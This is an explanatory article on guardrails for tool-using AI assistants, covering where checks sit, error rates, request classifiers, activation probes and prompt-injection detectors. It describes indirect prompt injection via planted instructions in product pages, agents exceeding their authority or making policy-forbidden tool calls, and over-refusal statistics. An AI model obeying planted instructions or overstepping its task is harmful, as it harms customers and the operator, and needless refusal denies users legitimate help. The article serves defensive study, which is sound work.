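# Input-side guardrails and audit logging for tool-using AI assistants

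## How a tool-using assistant works and where checks can sit

A tool-using AI assistant is a language model that can search documents and operate other software before it answers. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, feeds text to the model and scans its replies for tool calls, which are structured requests to run other software. The harness runs that software and returns the result to the model. A guardrail is a check outside the main model that can allow, block, change or flag what passes through it. A checkpoint is a place in this sequence where a guardrail runs.

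Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but training only makes a bad reply less likely. A guardrail can block a refund before it reaches the payment system, whatever the model wrote. This matters more for an assistant with tools than for a chatbot, because software can discard a bad sentence and generate another, but a deleted file or a leaked password "cannot be revoked by re-sampling the next token" (Yang, 2026, *AgentTrust*).

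### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that can search the help pages, look up orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that the kettle in their last order arrived cracked and asks for a refund. In a step called retrieval, the harness searches the help pages for the words in the message and adds the best matches, including the returns policy, to the model's input. In some assistants, the model starts the search through a tool call instead. The harness then sends the model the shop's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the retrieved pages and the customer's message.

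The model replies with a tool call, a few lines naming the order-lookup tool and the customer's account number. The harness runs the lookup and appends the result, which shows a $40 kettle delivered on Tuesday. The model runs again on the longer text and proposes another call, to refund $40 on that order. The harness passes the call to the payment system, which issues the refund and returns a confirmation as another tool result. On its third run, the model writes an answer telling the customer when to expect the money.

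After the model writes the refund call, the harness can hold it for as long as the developer likes before executing it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* shows this with a tool that cancels orders. The model proposes the cancellation, the run stops and returns a saved state, and the tool executes only once the application approves. The developer can store that state and resume the same run later.

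### What each checkpoint can still prevent

Checks can sit at four points along this route: on the request, on retrieved text and tool results, on the proposed call, and on the answer. Microsoft offers the same four in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, as does the data company Cloudera in *Guardrails in Agent Studio*. The Agent Control Specification, an open standard from Microsoft, has eight points because it adds startup and shutdown and separates what goes into each model run from what comes out.

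A check on the request can block the search, the lookup and the refund before any of them happens, but only if the harness waits for the result. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the company's software kit for building agents runs this check alongside the model by default to save time, so tools may already have run if the check triggers late. In the shop, the assistant could issue the refund before the check on the customer's message finishes. The kit has a setting that makes the harness wait.

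Checks on retrieved text and tool results run only after the search or tool has finished. By then, the query has been sent, along with any customer details in it, and any change the tool makes has already happened. For example, a check on a payment system's confirmation runs after the payment. These checks can still keep the text from reaching the model.

A check on a proposed tool call runs after the model has read everything in its context, including any text it should never have received, and after every earlier call in the run has taken effect. The customer's order history is already in the model's context, but the refund has not gone out. If an action can't be undone, this is the last point at which a check can prevent it. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect instead of relying on checks at the start and end of the workflow.

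A filter on the answer runs after all of this. It can stop the customer from reading about the refund, which may leave them with an error message and a payment they don't know about. It may not stop them if the answer appears on screen while the model is still writing it. In the streaming mode that Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes, the user receives finished segments until the filter detects something. The answer is also weak evidence about the steps before it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, points out that even a correct answer does not reveal whether the tool calls were justified.

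A team can easily leave a checkpoint empty without noticing. Microsoft describes an agent with a violence filter on user input and on output, but nothing that scans its tool calls or the tools' responses. The agent's settings also fully override those of the underlying model, so a team's careful configuration of the model may no longer apply.

A check's position determines what it can prevent, but what it can detect depends on the information the harness passes to it. Microsoft observes that classifiers often receive only isolated text, with no information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has read so far. In its example, a credential for the messaging service Slack is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has opened a confidential document. Some checkers receive much more context. The one in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM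 Agents?* (2026) received the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments of the proposed call and the tool's declared format.

### Four sources of trouble

The shop's assistant can go wrong in very different ways. A customer may make a harmful request, such as asking for a refund on a stranger's order. Even when the customer is honest, someone else may have planted instructions to redirect the assistant in a document or tool result, such as a product description written by an outside seller. This is known as indirect prompt injection. The assistant may also exceed its authority when nobody is hostile, for example by refunding a whole order when the customer complained about one item. Or it may make a simple mistake, such as refunding the wrong kettle when the customer bought two.

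A harmful request is visible in the customer's message. Planted instructions appear in the material the assistant retrieves, which is why Microsoft runs its detector for document attacks on tool responses as well as user input. When the assistant oversteps its task or makes a mistake, the message and documents may both be harmless, and the first visible sign of trouble is the tool call it proposes.

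Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides dangerous actions a little differently, into overeager behavior, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a model that pursues a goal of its own. The company said it did not see the last of these in practice at the time. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve, while a mistaken one has its facts wrong, for instance about who else uses a resource. The remedy in every case is to block the action, so a check on the refund call does not need to establish why the refund is wrong.

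How often each kind occurs in deployed assistants is much less clear. Yang states that the typical incident is accidental harm, not an attack, but the two works cited for this, AgentBench and ToolEmu, test agents in artificial environments and do not count real incidents. Better evidence supports the narrower claim that assistants break rules without an attacker's help. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service work. Without a guardrail, the agents executed at least 33 tool calls that the written policy forbade. These models are small and the figure is a raw count, so it does not give a rate for current commercial assistants.

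### Why "input" and "output" mislead

The vocabulary dates from 2023, when guardrails were mostly used on chatbots. NVIDIA open-sourced its NeMo Guardrails toolkit on April 25, 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots*, 2023). Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) describe the toolkit in *NeMo Guardrails* as a proxy between user and model, with one moderation step on the incoming message and another on the outgoing reply.

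Meta followed in December with Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model that labels a text "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories it violates. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built it because existing moderation services enforced fixed policies and did not distinguish the risk in a user's message from the risk in an assistant's reply. Llama Guard treats these as separate tasks and switches between them when the wording of its instructions changes. Later tools check more than the conversation. *guardscope* (2026) lists, among others, LlamaFirewall, which scans the code an agent writes and compares the agent's behavior with its stated goal, and GuardAgent, which checks an agent's actions.

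With a chatbot, "input" meant the user's message and "output" meant the reply. Tools make these terms ambiguous, because a proposed tool call is both the model's output and the tool's input. OpenAI calls the check on this call an "input tool guardrail", while Anthropic calls it the "output layer". The terms are also reversed for tool results, which OpenAI checks with "output tool guardrails" and Anthropic scans with its "input layer". NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* avoids the problem by using "execution rails" for checks on calls, arguments and results, though in the 2023 paper the same phrase meant any custom check on the model's input or output.

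| Checkpoint | Microsoft Foundry | OpenAI | Anthropic | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request | user input | input guardrail | – | input rail |
| Retrieved text and tool results | tool response | output tool guardrail | input layer | retrieval rail, execution rail |
| The proposed tool call | tool call | input tool guardrail | output layer | execution rail |
| The answer | output | output guardrail | – | output rail |

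Classifying checks by when they run is more reliable than classifying them by whether they inspect the model's input or output. An input-side check runs before the event it guards against, such as a document search or a refund. A check on a proposed refund is therefore input-side, even though the model has already produced output. An output filter checks the assistant's answer before the user sees it.

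### Verdicts and error rates

A guardrail can return five kinds of verdict. Allow lets the item through unchanged. Block stops it. Redact removes or masks part of it, as when Cloudera's software replaces sensitive data with a placeholder. Warn lets it through with a note attached, and escalate hands the case to a person.

A check that blocks a tool call can either let the run continue or end it. OpenAI's tool guardrails can skip a single call and give the agent a message instead, or raise an error that halts the run. The checks in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) return corrective feedback, for example that a required customer number is missing, and the agent may try again up to a set limit. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, a blocked call ended the run. A wrongful block requires one retry if the agent can continue, but loses the whole task if the run ends.

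A check's false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests or actions that it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful ones that it lets through. A stricter setting usually lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate. Users experience false positives as over-refusal, meaning that the assistant declines a legitimate request.

The share of a check's blocks that are mistakes depends on how rare the harm is, as well as on the two error rates. Suppose the shop's assistant proposes 10,000 proper refunds and 100 improper ones in a month, and the check has a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 10%. It stops 90 of the improper refunds and 200 of the proper ones, so more than two thirds of its blocks are wrong. Each additional check in a run also makes a wrongful block more likely. If the shop guards every checkpoint, the kettle refund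 goes through seven checks: one on the message, one on the help pages, two on proposed calls, two on tool results and one on the answer. If each wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate items, independently of the others, the chance that an honest customer is blocked at least once is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%.

Published rates also depend on the test set. Using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with moderation on both the message and the reply, Rebedea and colleagues blocked close to 99% of harmful prompts and 2% of helpful ones. The model alone stopped 93% of the harmful prompts. But they had picked the harmful prompts with the highest harm scores in their source, which are presumably among the easier ones to recognize. If a system has verdicts other than allow and block, someone also has to decide whether a warning counts as a pass. Yang groups verdicts by whether the action runs, which it does after an allow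 or a warning but not after a block or a referral for review.

### When the check itself fails

A guardrail sometimes crashes, times out or returns something unreadable. It fails open if the assistant then continues as though the verdict had been "allow", and fails closed if the assistant stops as though the verdict had been "block".

Some widely available products fail open by default. If the filter in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered with an ordinary success code, and the developer can find out only by checking the results for an error message. OpenAI's guardrails library also continues when a check cannot run, and it reports that nothing triggered. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "Fail-Safe Mode" and calls the strict alternative, which raises an error, "Fail-Secure". These labels are easy to misread because Yang uses "fail-safe" for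 nearly the opposite rule, in which any internal failure of the checker sends the action to review. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* fails closed on invalid replies, errors and timeouts.

When a check fails closed, an outage in the checker becomes an outage in the assistant. The shop can make this choice separately for each kind of request. If the checker goes down for an hour, the assistant can keep answering questions about opening times with little risk, while refunds can wait or go to a member of staff. If the shop lets a check fail open, the audit log (the protected record that lets someone else later reconstruct what the system did) has to show that the check never ran, or a reviewer will mistake the missing verdict for an approval.

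## Screening the user's request before retrieval or tool calls

A check on the request can stop the assistant before it acts, but it has less information than any later check. It receives the message, the earlier conversation if the harness passes it along, and sometimes account or session details that the shop's app attaches.

### Fixed rules and trained classifiers

The simplest request check is a rule in ordinary code. Pydantic, which makes software for building agents, gives the example of a function that rejects any message containing "api_key". Such a rule takes almost no time to run and always gives the same result for the same message. A blocked message never reaches the model, so it uses no tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies usually charge. But the rule matches words regardless of their meaning. If an online shop blocked every message containing "stolen", it would turn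 away customers whose parcels had been stolen, and it would still miss fraudulent requests that used different words.

One way to screen requests is to train a classifier on labeled examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a freely downloadable classifier from Astroware AI, with versions of 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The company wrote a policy with 2,940 narrow subcategories, generated training prompts for each, and paired every harmful subcategory with harmless prompts on the same topic and in similar vocabulary. For example, a request for help with arson and a question about fire investigation may both mention accelerants, so that word alone doesn't show whether a request is harmful. Of the 1.26 million final prompts, 35% were harmful, 48% were harmless but close to a policy boundary, and 17% were ordinary requests.

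When a message arrives, the classifier picks the most probable of 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a policy category. The application receives the verdict ("safe" or "unsafe"), the category, a confidence score and any other categories that apply. Developers might automatically block a request classified with high confidence as seeking a cyberattack, but send a less certain case of regulated advice to a larger model or a person. Teams can also use the labels to find which policy causes most of their wrongful blocks.

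Across seven public benchmarks, the smaller version averaged a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. The larger version lowered the false positive rate to 3.5%. The developer ran these tests itself and attributes most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks.

An average over benchmarks can also hide large differences between scores. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports F1 scores for Meta's Llama Guard 4. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 scored 98.5 on SimpleSafetyTests but only 50.9 on ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations between people and AI systems. The paper comes from Exstill, which has a competing guard, though it ran every model on the same items. To find out how a classifier will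 treat its customers, a shop has to test it on their messages.

### A general model with a written policy

A general language model can also screen requests without special training. The developer puts the policy in the model's prompt and asks whether the request complies, so policy changes take effect as soon as someone edits the prompt.

In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) chose this method for customer-facing assistants at Uber after trying three others. Comparing each message with stored examples of allowed and forbidden requests was the fastest, but it did poorly on new kinds of request, and every assistant needed its own set of examples. A fine-tuned classifier did well on the assistants in its training data and worse on others. A hybrid that sent only unclear cases to a language model was accurate but required the team to maintain two systems.

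Uber's check holds each request until the verdict arrives, so the team wanted an answer within about 100 milliseconds. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could not reliably meet this limit over the network. The team therefore compared models it could run itself, using requests to one representative assistant:

| Model | Legitimate requests approved | Adversarial requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
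| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 15% | 95 ms |

The fastest model was unusable because it rejected a third to a half of legitimate requests. The chosen model rejected almost none and was 55 milliseconds faster than Qwen3-VL-30B, but it approved about twice as many adversarial requests.

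The wording of the policy mattered as well. Pal and colleagues built a test of 2,180 messages, including users' requests and assistants' replies, around four imaginary assistants for office work, Slack, banking and travel. When the checking model had only a general description of the assistant, it approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. A list of permitted purposes cut this to 9.9%, and one round of revision cut it to 4.7%. With a list of forbidden purposes instead, the model approved 49.0%. It caught most attacks but only 14.5% of requests that were just out of scope, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking assistant. Using both lists raised the false positive rate from 3.6% to 8.2%.

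The test favors the list of permitted purposes, however, because its labels came from that list. A shop's real customers will make legitimate requests that nobody thought to list. Uber's team tries to find these requests before the check blocks them. A language model drafts the list from the assistant's code, tools and instructions, and the check then runs in "shadow mode", recording verdicts on live traffic without enforcing them. The team adds the legitimate requests that the draft missed.

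Uber's model gives a quick verdict, while a model that first reasons through a long policy takes more time and computing power. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what its own reasoning model checks, and sometimes lets the assistant continue before the check finishes.

### Probes that read the model's internal activity

As a language model processes a message, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Because the main model computes them anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The company has since deployed such probes in Gemini, its main family of models.

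The simplest probe multiplies the activations of each token by a set of learned weights and averages the results. For a message x with n tokens, whose activations at one layer are h₁ to hₙ, it computes

z = b + (1/n) Σ w·hⱼ

where w and b are learned in training. It then converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula p(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Averaging scores across tokens works tolerably on short messages but poorly on very long ones, where a single passage barely changes the average. In the Google DeepMind tests, the averaging probe missed 99% of the harmful requests in very long prompts. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens instead caught nearly all of them, but one version also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The preferred design takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of the harmful long prompts and flagged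 1.2% of the ordinary ones. Neither the probes nor the language models in the study were reliable against people who adapted their requests to avoid detection.

Only someone who runs the main model can use a probe. Manohararajah and Thangarasa point out that a shop that rents a model over the internet has no access to its activations. Each new model also needs a new probe. A probe can run only after the main model has processed the message. If the harness searches the help pages before it calls the model, as in the kettle example, the search will already have happened by then, but the order lookup and the refund will not.

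### From a score to a verdict

Most of these methods can produce a score p(x) for a message x. The developer chooses a threshold τ, and the check blocks the message if p(x) is greater than τ. A message that scores 0.7 is blocked at a threshold of 0.5 and allowed at 0.9. The score isn't necessarily the chance that the message is harmful. A classifier trained on a collection in which a third of the prompts are harmful may give scores that are far too high for a shop that receives almost no harmful prompts.

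Choosing the threshold means deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues chose the one with the lowest weighted average of error rates on a set of trial prompts:

weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ(τ) / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ(τ) is the error rate on one type of prompt at threshold τ, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights are 50 for flagging an ordinary request, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging a legitimate question about computer security. Wrongly flagging an ordinary request therefore counts ten times as much as missing an attack.

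A weighted error rate can make a check look better at catching harm than it is. The preferred probe had an overall weighted error of 2.6%, yet it missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26% of multi-turn attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that read the same prompts, missed 8.6% of the short attacks and 13.5% of the multi-turn ones. Another developer could reasonably choose different weights, especially if the assistant can take irreversible actions.

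In the earlier refund example, most blocks were wrong because harm was rare, so the threshold also has to suit the amount of harmful traffic. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful, and its check catches 95% of these and blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 of the 100 harmful requests and 99 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Of 194 blocks, 51% hit legitimate users, even though the check is right about 99% of the time. In general, if h is the harmful share of requests, c is the share of harmful requests that the check catches and f is its false positive rate, then

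share of blocks that are wrong = f(1 − h) / [f(1 − h) + ch]

If only one request in a thousand is harmful, 91% of the blocks are wrong. If 1% of requests are harmful, as in the original example, the shop would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% to reduce wrongful blocks to one in ten blocks.

Rates this low are possible, at least for a narrow policy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on live traffic, without enforcing their verdicts. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier system. The false positive rate can't be appreciably higher than 0.05%, since the flagged traffic includes every false positive. But these classifiers also read the model's reply, so the figure doesn't measure request screening alone.

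According to this formula and HaloGuard's benchmark rates, about 82% of the smaller version's blocks would be wrong if 1% of traffic were harmful. This probably overstates the problem, because some of the benchmarks deliberately include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while a shop's customers mostly ask ordinary questions about products.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a check that uses little compute runs on every request, and a second check that uses more runs only on the requests the first one flags. If the first check uses c₁ compute per request, the second uses c₂, and the first flags a share q of requests, the average compute per request is c₁ + qc₂.

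In an intermediate version of the Anthropic system, the first check needed about a third as much compute as the second and sent on roughly 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second check on everything. The first check accounted for more than three quarters of the remaining compute, so Cunningham and colleagues later replaced it with a probe.

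The first check, which uses little compute, can have many false positives because the second, more compute-intensive check can correct them. If the shop's first check flags 10% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly blocks 5% of those, only 0.5% of legitimate customers are refused. Misses add up, however, because a harmful request that the first check lets through never reaches the second. If the first check misses 4% of harmful requests and the second misses 5% of those it receives, the two together miss 8.8%. This is why Anthropic set the threshold of its first check low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier tests.

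Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. It allows a request if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, blocks it if the score is at or above τ₂, and sends anything in between to a language model. The probe can block a request by itself, unlike Anthropic's cheap check. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. They report that a cascade that beats Flash costs roughly a fiftieth as much to run. That is well below 8%, presumably because the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average and so cheaper to check. The cost saving is clearer than the accuracy gain, since the error bars for most settings overlap.

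### Holding the request or checking it in parallel

By default, OpenAI's agent software checks the request while the model runs, so a tool may act before the check finishes. Developers can prevent this by making the harness wait for the result.

Suppose the shop's check is a slow reasoning model that takes three seconds and runs while the assistant works. The assistant needs one second to propose the order lookup, a fifth of a second to run it and another second to propose the refund. The refund goes out after 2.2 seconds, and the check blocks the request 0.8 seconds later. The harness can still stop the assistant from writing its answer, but it's too late to stop the refund. A faster check would usually finish before the refund, but a busy server could delay it by a few seconds. Only a check that holds the request until it finishes can guarantee that no refund goes out first.

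With a parallel check, the customer waits only for the slower of the two processes instead of for both in turn. OpenAI recommends this when a quick response matters more than avoiding wasted work, and recommends holding the request when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. Uber's check adds about a tenth of a second, which is hardly noticeable in an assistant that takes several seconds to answer, so running such a fast check in parallel has little benefit.

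As a compromise, the harness could start the model immediately but hold its first tool call until the screening verdict arrives. A late block would then waste only some tokens. The harness would also have to hold any search that it starts on its own.

In OpenAI's software, request checks run only for the first agent in a workflow. If the shop's front-desk agent passes a case to a separate refunds agent, the refunds agent starts without a request check of its own, so holding the request does not help at that step.

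### A university assistant that refuses before searching

*Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about academic policy at the University of South Carolina. Its first component classifies each question and refuses prohibited ones with a standard message before any search begins. Students may not ask for course recommendations, speculation about policy decisions or personal data. If a question is permitted, the assistant searches the university's policy documents, and a language model drafts an answer from the results. Another check then corrects minor violations in the draft or rejects it if the violations are serious.

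The university tested these safeguards on 30 queries, of which 14 were unsafe, 15 were harmless and one was out of scope. The assistant refused 12 of the 14 unsafe queries, or 86%, and answered 14 of the 15 harmless ones, or 93%. It refused all five requests for course recommendations and all three for personal data, but only four of the five that invited speculation. These figures exclude the out-of-scope query because a lack of search results, not the safeguards, led the assistant to decline it.

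A test this small leaves the true rates very uncertain. The assistant refused 12 of 14 unsafe queries and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones, which gives 95% confidence intervals of about 60% to 96% for the refusal rate and 70% to 99% for the answer rate. Nearly half of the test queries were unsafe, presumably a far higher share than among real students' questions. If 1% of real questions were unsafe and the measured rates held, almost nine in ten refusals would be of harmless questions, but that estimate depends on the single harmless query that the assistant failed to answer. All the queries were single messages, and the test used a smaller model than the one Torkian and Zhou describe for writing answers.

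The results combine the check before the search with the check on the draft, so they don't show how many unsafe questions the first check would have stopped by itself. Some of the 12 refusals may have come only after the assistant had retrieved documents and written an answer.

One of the two failures would have been hard for any request check to prevent, because there was nothing wrong with the question. A student asked about the university's Aiken campus, but the search returned documents from the Columbia campus, and the draft check did not detect the mismatch.

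When Carolina Guide rejects a question as out of scope, it looks for related policy documents and offers the student reworded questions to click on. This adds about 150 milliseconds. The university has not yet tested whether students find the suggestions useful.

### Why the check should read the request without the documents

In many assistants, the harness combines the user's message and the retrieved documents into one long text for the model. A developer might find it convenient to give the request check the same text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects the check's verdicts.

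"RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?" tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b with a safety prompt. Each model judged every query twice, once alone and once with the top five English Wikipedia search results for that query attached. The articles did not make the queries any less harmful, so a reliable guard should have given the same verdict both times.

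On average, the guards changed their verdict on 10.9% of queries, ranging from 3% to 24%. About 72% of these changes were from right to wrong: the guard recognized the query as harmful on its own but called it safe when the articles were attached. The same guards judged about 54,000 answers from eight language models, with and without the articles, and changed 8.4% of those verdicts. She et al. labeled 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were from right to wrong.

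A single article caused most of the effect, and articles chosen at random also changed verdicts, so the harm seems to come from the presence of ordinary informational text. The guards also changed about 14% of their verdicts on 1,569 safe queries, taken from benchmarks of harmless prompts that guards tend to refuse. Most of these changes corrected a wrongful block and only a third were from right to wrong, which supports this explanation.

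Attaching documents therefore has much the same effect as raising the threshold. More harmful requests get through, and fewer legitimate ones are blocked. A team that started passing documents to its check might see fewer complaints about over-refusal and think the check had improved, without noticing that it missed more harmful requests.

Simple remedies did little. When gpt-oss-120b judged requests, more reasoning reduced the changes by about half a percentage point. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes on requests for three of the five, but increased the share that went from right to wrong for four of the five.

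The request check should receive the user's message before the harness adds any search results. The check can then run before the search and prevent it if the verdict is a block. Documents need a separate check that tests for something different. The request check also needs the earlier messages in the conversation. "Do the same for the other one" is impossible to judge without them, and the probe results above show how many attacks a check can miss when the harm emerges over several turns.

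The study covers only five general-purpose guards and one document collection, Wikipedia, whose articles are quite different from documents such as a shop's returns policy. It also covers only queries whose harm is apparent from their wording. When a retrieved document changes what a request would lead to, the guard may be right to change its verdict.

### What the request does not reveal

A request check can only assess what the user asks for. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) isolates this factor by giving an agent two requests with the same web address. One asks for a summary of the page, and the other asks the agent to use it for something harmful. Since the page is identical, any difference in risk comes from the request, so the relevant evidence is available to a check that reads the request.

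A check that reads only the user's message before retrieval cannot detect instructions planted in the content the assistant later retrieves. Suppose two customers send a shop's assistant the same message, asking whether a kettle is safe to use on a gas stove. One product page contains ordinary specifications, while an outside seller has planted instructions in the other. Because the messages are identical, the check must give both the same verdict.

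A request such as "Please refund my broken kettle" also does not determine which order the assistant will look up or how it will react if the lookup fails. Even a request with an order number may be legitimate from one account and fraudulent from another. The harness can give the check the customer's identity, but the record of who placed the order may not be available to the check until the lookup runs.

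*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines unsafe tool use by how well an action fits the tool, the authorization for it and the source of the instruction behind it. A check that runs before the assistant starts work has no action to compare with these. Pal and colleagues therefore leave planted instructions out of their evaluation of Uber's check, and their guardrails do not inspect the steps between the request and the answer. Most guard models have a similar limit. According to *ToolSafe* (2026), they are designed to moderate text and can't reason about tool calls.

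## Screening documents and tool results before the model reads them

The request check finds nothing wrong with a question about a kettle and a gas stove, so the harness fetches the product page. Nothing has checked that page, the order record, the courier's tracking update or anything else that a search or tool returns during the run. If one of them contains a planted instruction and the attack works, the model follows the instruction as if the user had given it, as Anthropic explains in its system card for Claude Opus 5.

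An outside seller who plants an instruction in one product description reaches every customer whose question brings up that page, without having to pick a victim. Anthropic considers these attacks especially dangerous when an assistant can both read private data and act for the user, and the shop's assistant does both.

AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* advises developers to filter retrieved content and tool results as rigorously as users' messages. It places teams that check only users' messages at the lowest of its five maturity levels.

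### What the detector looks for

A detector has to flag text that is aimed at the assistant and would redirect it, without flagging every command. Ordinary documents are full of instructions for people, such as a line in a kettle manual about keeping the base dry or a rule in a returns policy about when staff should refuse a refund.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes an injection detector from Oracle, part of a larger set of guardrails for systems with one or more agents. A general language model, Google's Gemma 4, checks recent tool results for text that works as a live instruction to the assistant. Its prompt separates such instructions from quoted text, interface text and receipts for completed actions. Private data alone does not count as an injection, and the model lets uncertain cases through.

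The detector also receives the user's latest message as context for the task, but doesn't classify that message. The reverse arrangement, giving documents to a guard that checks the user's request, changed guards' verdicts in tests by She and colleagues.

Kachuee and colleagues tuned their prompts on 2,200 examples from other benchmarks and required a false positive rate of at most 1%. At a 1% rate, a long task with 20 harmless results would still have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming errors are independent.

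### What to do with suspect text

If the detector flags the kettle's product page, the harness can drop the page, cut out the suspicious passage, have a second model summarize the page, or pass on the whole page with a warning.

Dropping the whole page removes the planted instruction, but the model then has no source for the customer's question about gas stoves and either reports this or answers from general knowledge. Cutting out only the planted passage keeps the specifications, but the software must find exactly where the passage starts and ends, because a wrong cut could leave half the instruction or remove a safety notice. A summary loses details that nobody requested, and the model that writes it also has to read the suspect text. Adding a warning keeps the full page, but leaves the decision about whether to follow the instruction to the model it targets.

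Kachuee and colleagues compared several methods that resemble these on OverThink, a benchmark of 332 factual questions. Each question comes with one clean document and seven altered versions, whose added text draws the model into long and irrelevant reasoning. An attack succeeds if the model uses at least twice as many reasoning tokens as it did with the clean document, and at least 256 more. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra were:

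| Treatment of retrieved text | Successful attacks | Correct answers with clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 34.5% | 81.3% |
| Block what the detector flags (MAS-Guard) | 0.0% | 80.7% |
| Hide all of it from the main model (FIDES) | 0.0% | 49.1% |
| Mark all of it as untrusted data (Delimiter) | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| Add a reminder after all of it (Sandwich) | 37.2% | 82.8% |

The shares of correct answers have margins of error of about five percentage points, so only FIDES clearly made the assistant less useful here. FIDES is similar to summarizing but much stricter. The main model receives a label in place of the document and can send questions about the document to a second model that has no tools. The main model gets back only a yes or no, or a choice from a short list, which is often too little to answer a factual question.

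The main drawback of blocking is that the assistant loses any useful information in a poisoned document. The table leaves this out because Kachuee and colleagues measured usefulness only on clean tasks, so the 80.7% shows only that the detector rarely blocked harmless documents. Before choosing between a block and a warning, the shop would need to know how often the assistant could still answer after losing a document that was both poisoned and useful.

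Marking text as untrusted did very well on this benchmark and kept every word of the document, but it did worse elsewhere. Across all six benchmarks, it reduced success on harmless tasks from 50.0% to 45.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 50.7% to 38.7% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B. One likely reason is that the researchers also marked users' messages as untrusted, which told the model to treat genuine requests as data. Marking only the documents might reduce the loss.

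There is less evidence on cutting text out. ACI-Sentinel keeps only the excerpts relevant to the user's question, though it filters what agents write rather than the documents they read. GPT-5.6 Terra's overall attack rate was 27.8% with this filter and 27.1% with no guardrail. In one case, the filter cut a message down to the requested code but kept the comment planted in that code.

MAS-Guard's result on OverThink can be attributed mostly to the detector, because the attacks arrive in retrieved documents and the system's other policies were inactive. The detector's effect is harder to isolate on Agent Security Bench, where the checks inside each agent reduced successful attacks from 44.6% to 15.0%, because the benchmark also includes attacks in the user's message and the agent's memory, and the same set of checks also screens requests and tool calls.

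### Claude Code's injection probe

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a warning to suspicious content instead of blocking it. In auto mode, which replaces most of the user's approvals with automated checks, a detector scans web pages, files, command output and replies from outside tools before the agent reads them. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the harness passes it on with a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. Anthropic calls the detector a probe but doesn't specify in its descriptions whether it reads activations, as the Google DeepMind probes do.

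A false alarm therefore only adds a few lines of unnecessary text, whereas a wrongful block could keep the agent from reading a file it needs. Because the agent may ignore the warning, Anthropic pairs the probe with a check on the agent's actions. That check never reads tool results, so a planted instruction has to get past the probe, get the agent to follow it, and still produce an action that looks harmless and in line with the user's request.

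When the agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the second agent's report is also text from outside, and the second agent may have read something hostile while working. Auto mode reviews everything the second agent did before its report goes back. If the review finds a problem, auto mode again adds a warning instead of discarding the work.

The system card for Opus 5 includes a test of the probes without the action check. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker had practiced on the same scenarios against earlier models.

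| Model | Successful attempts, without and with probes | Scenarios breached at least once, without and with probes |
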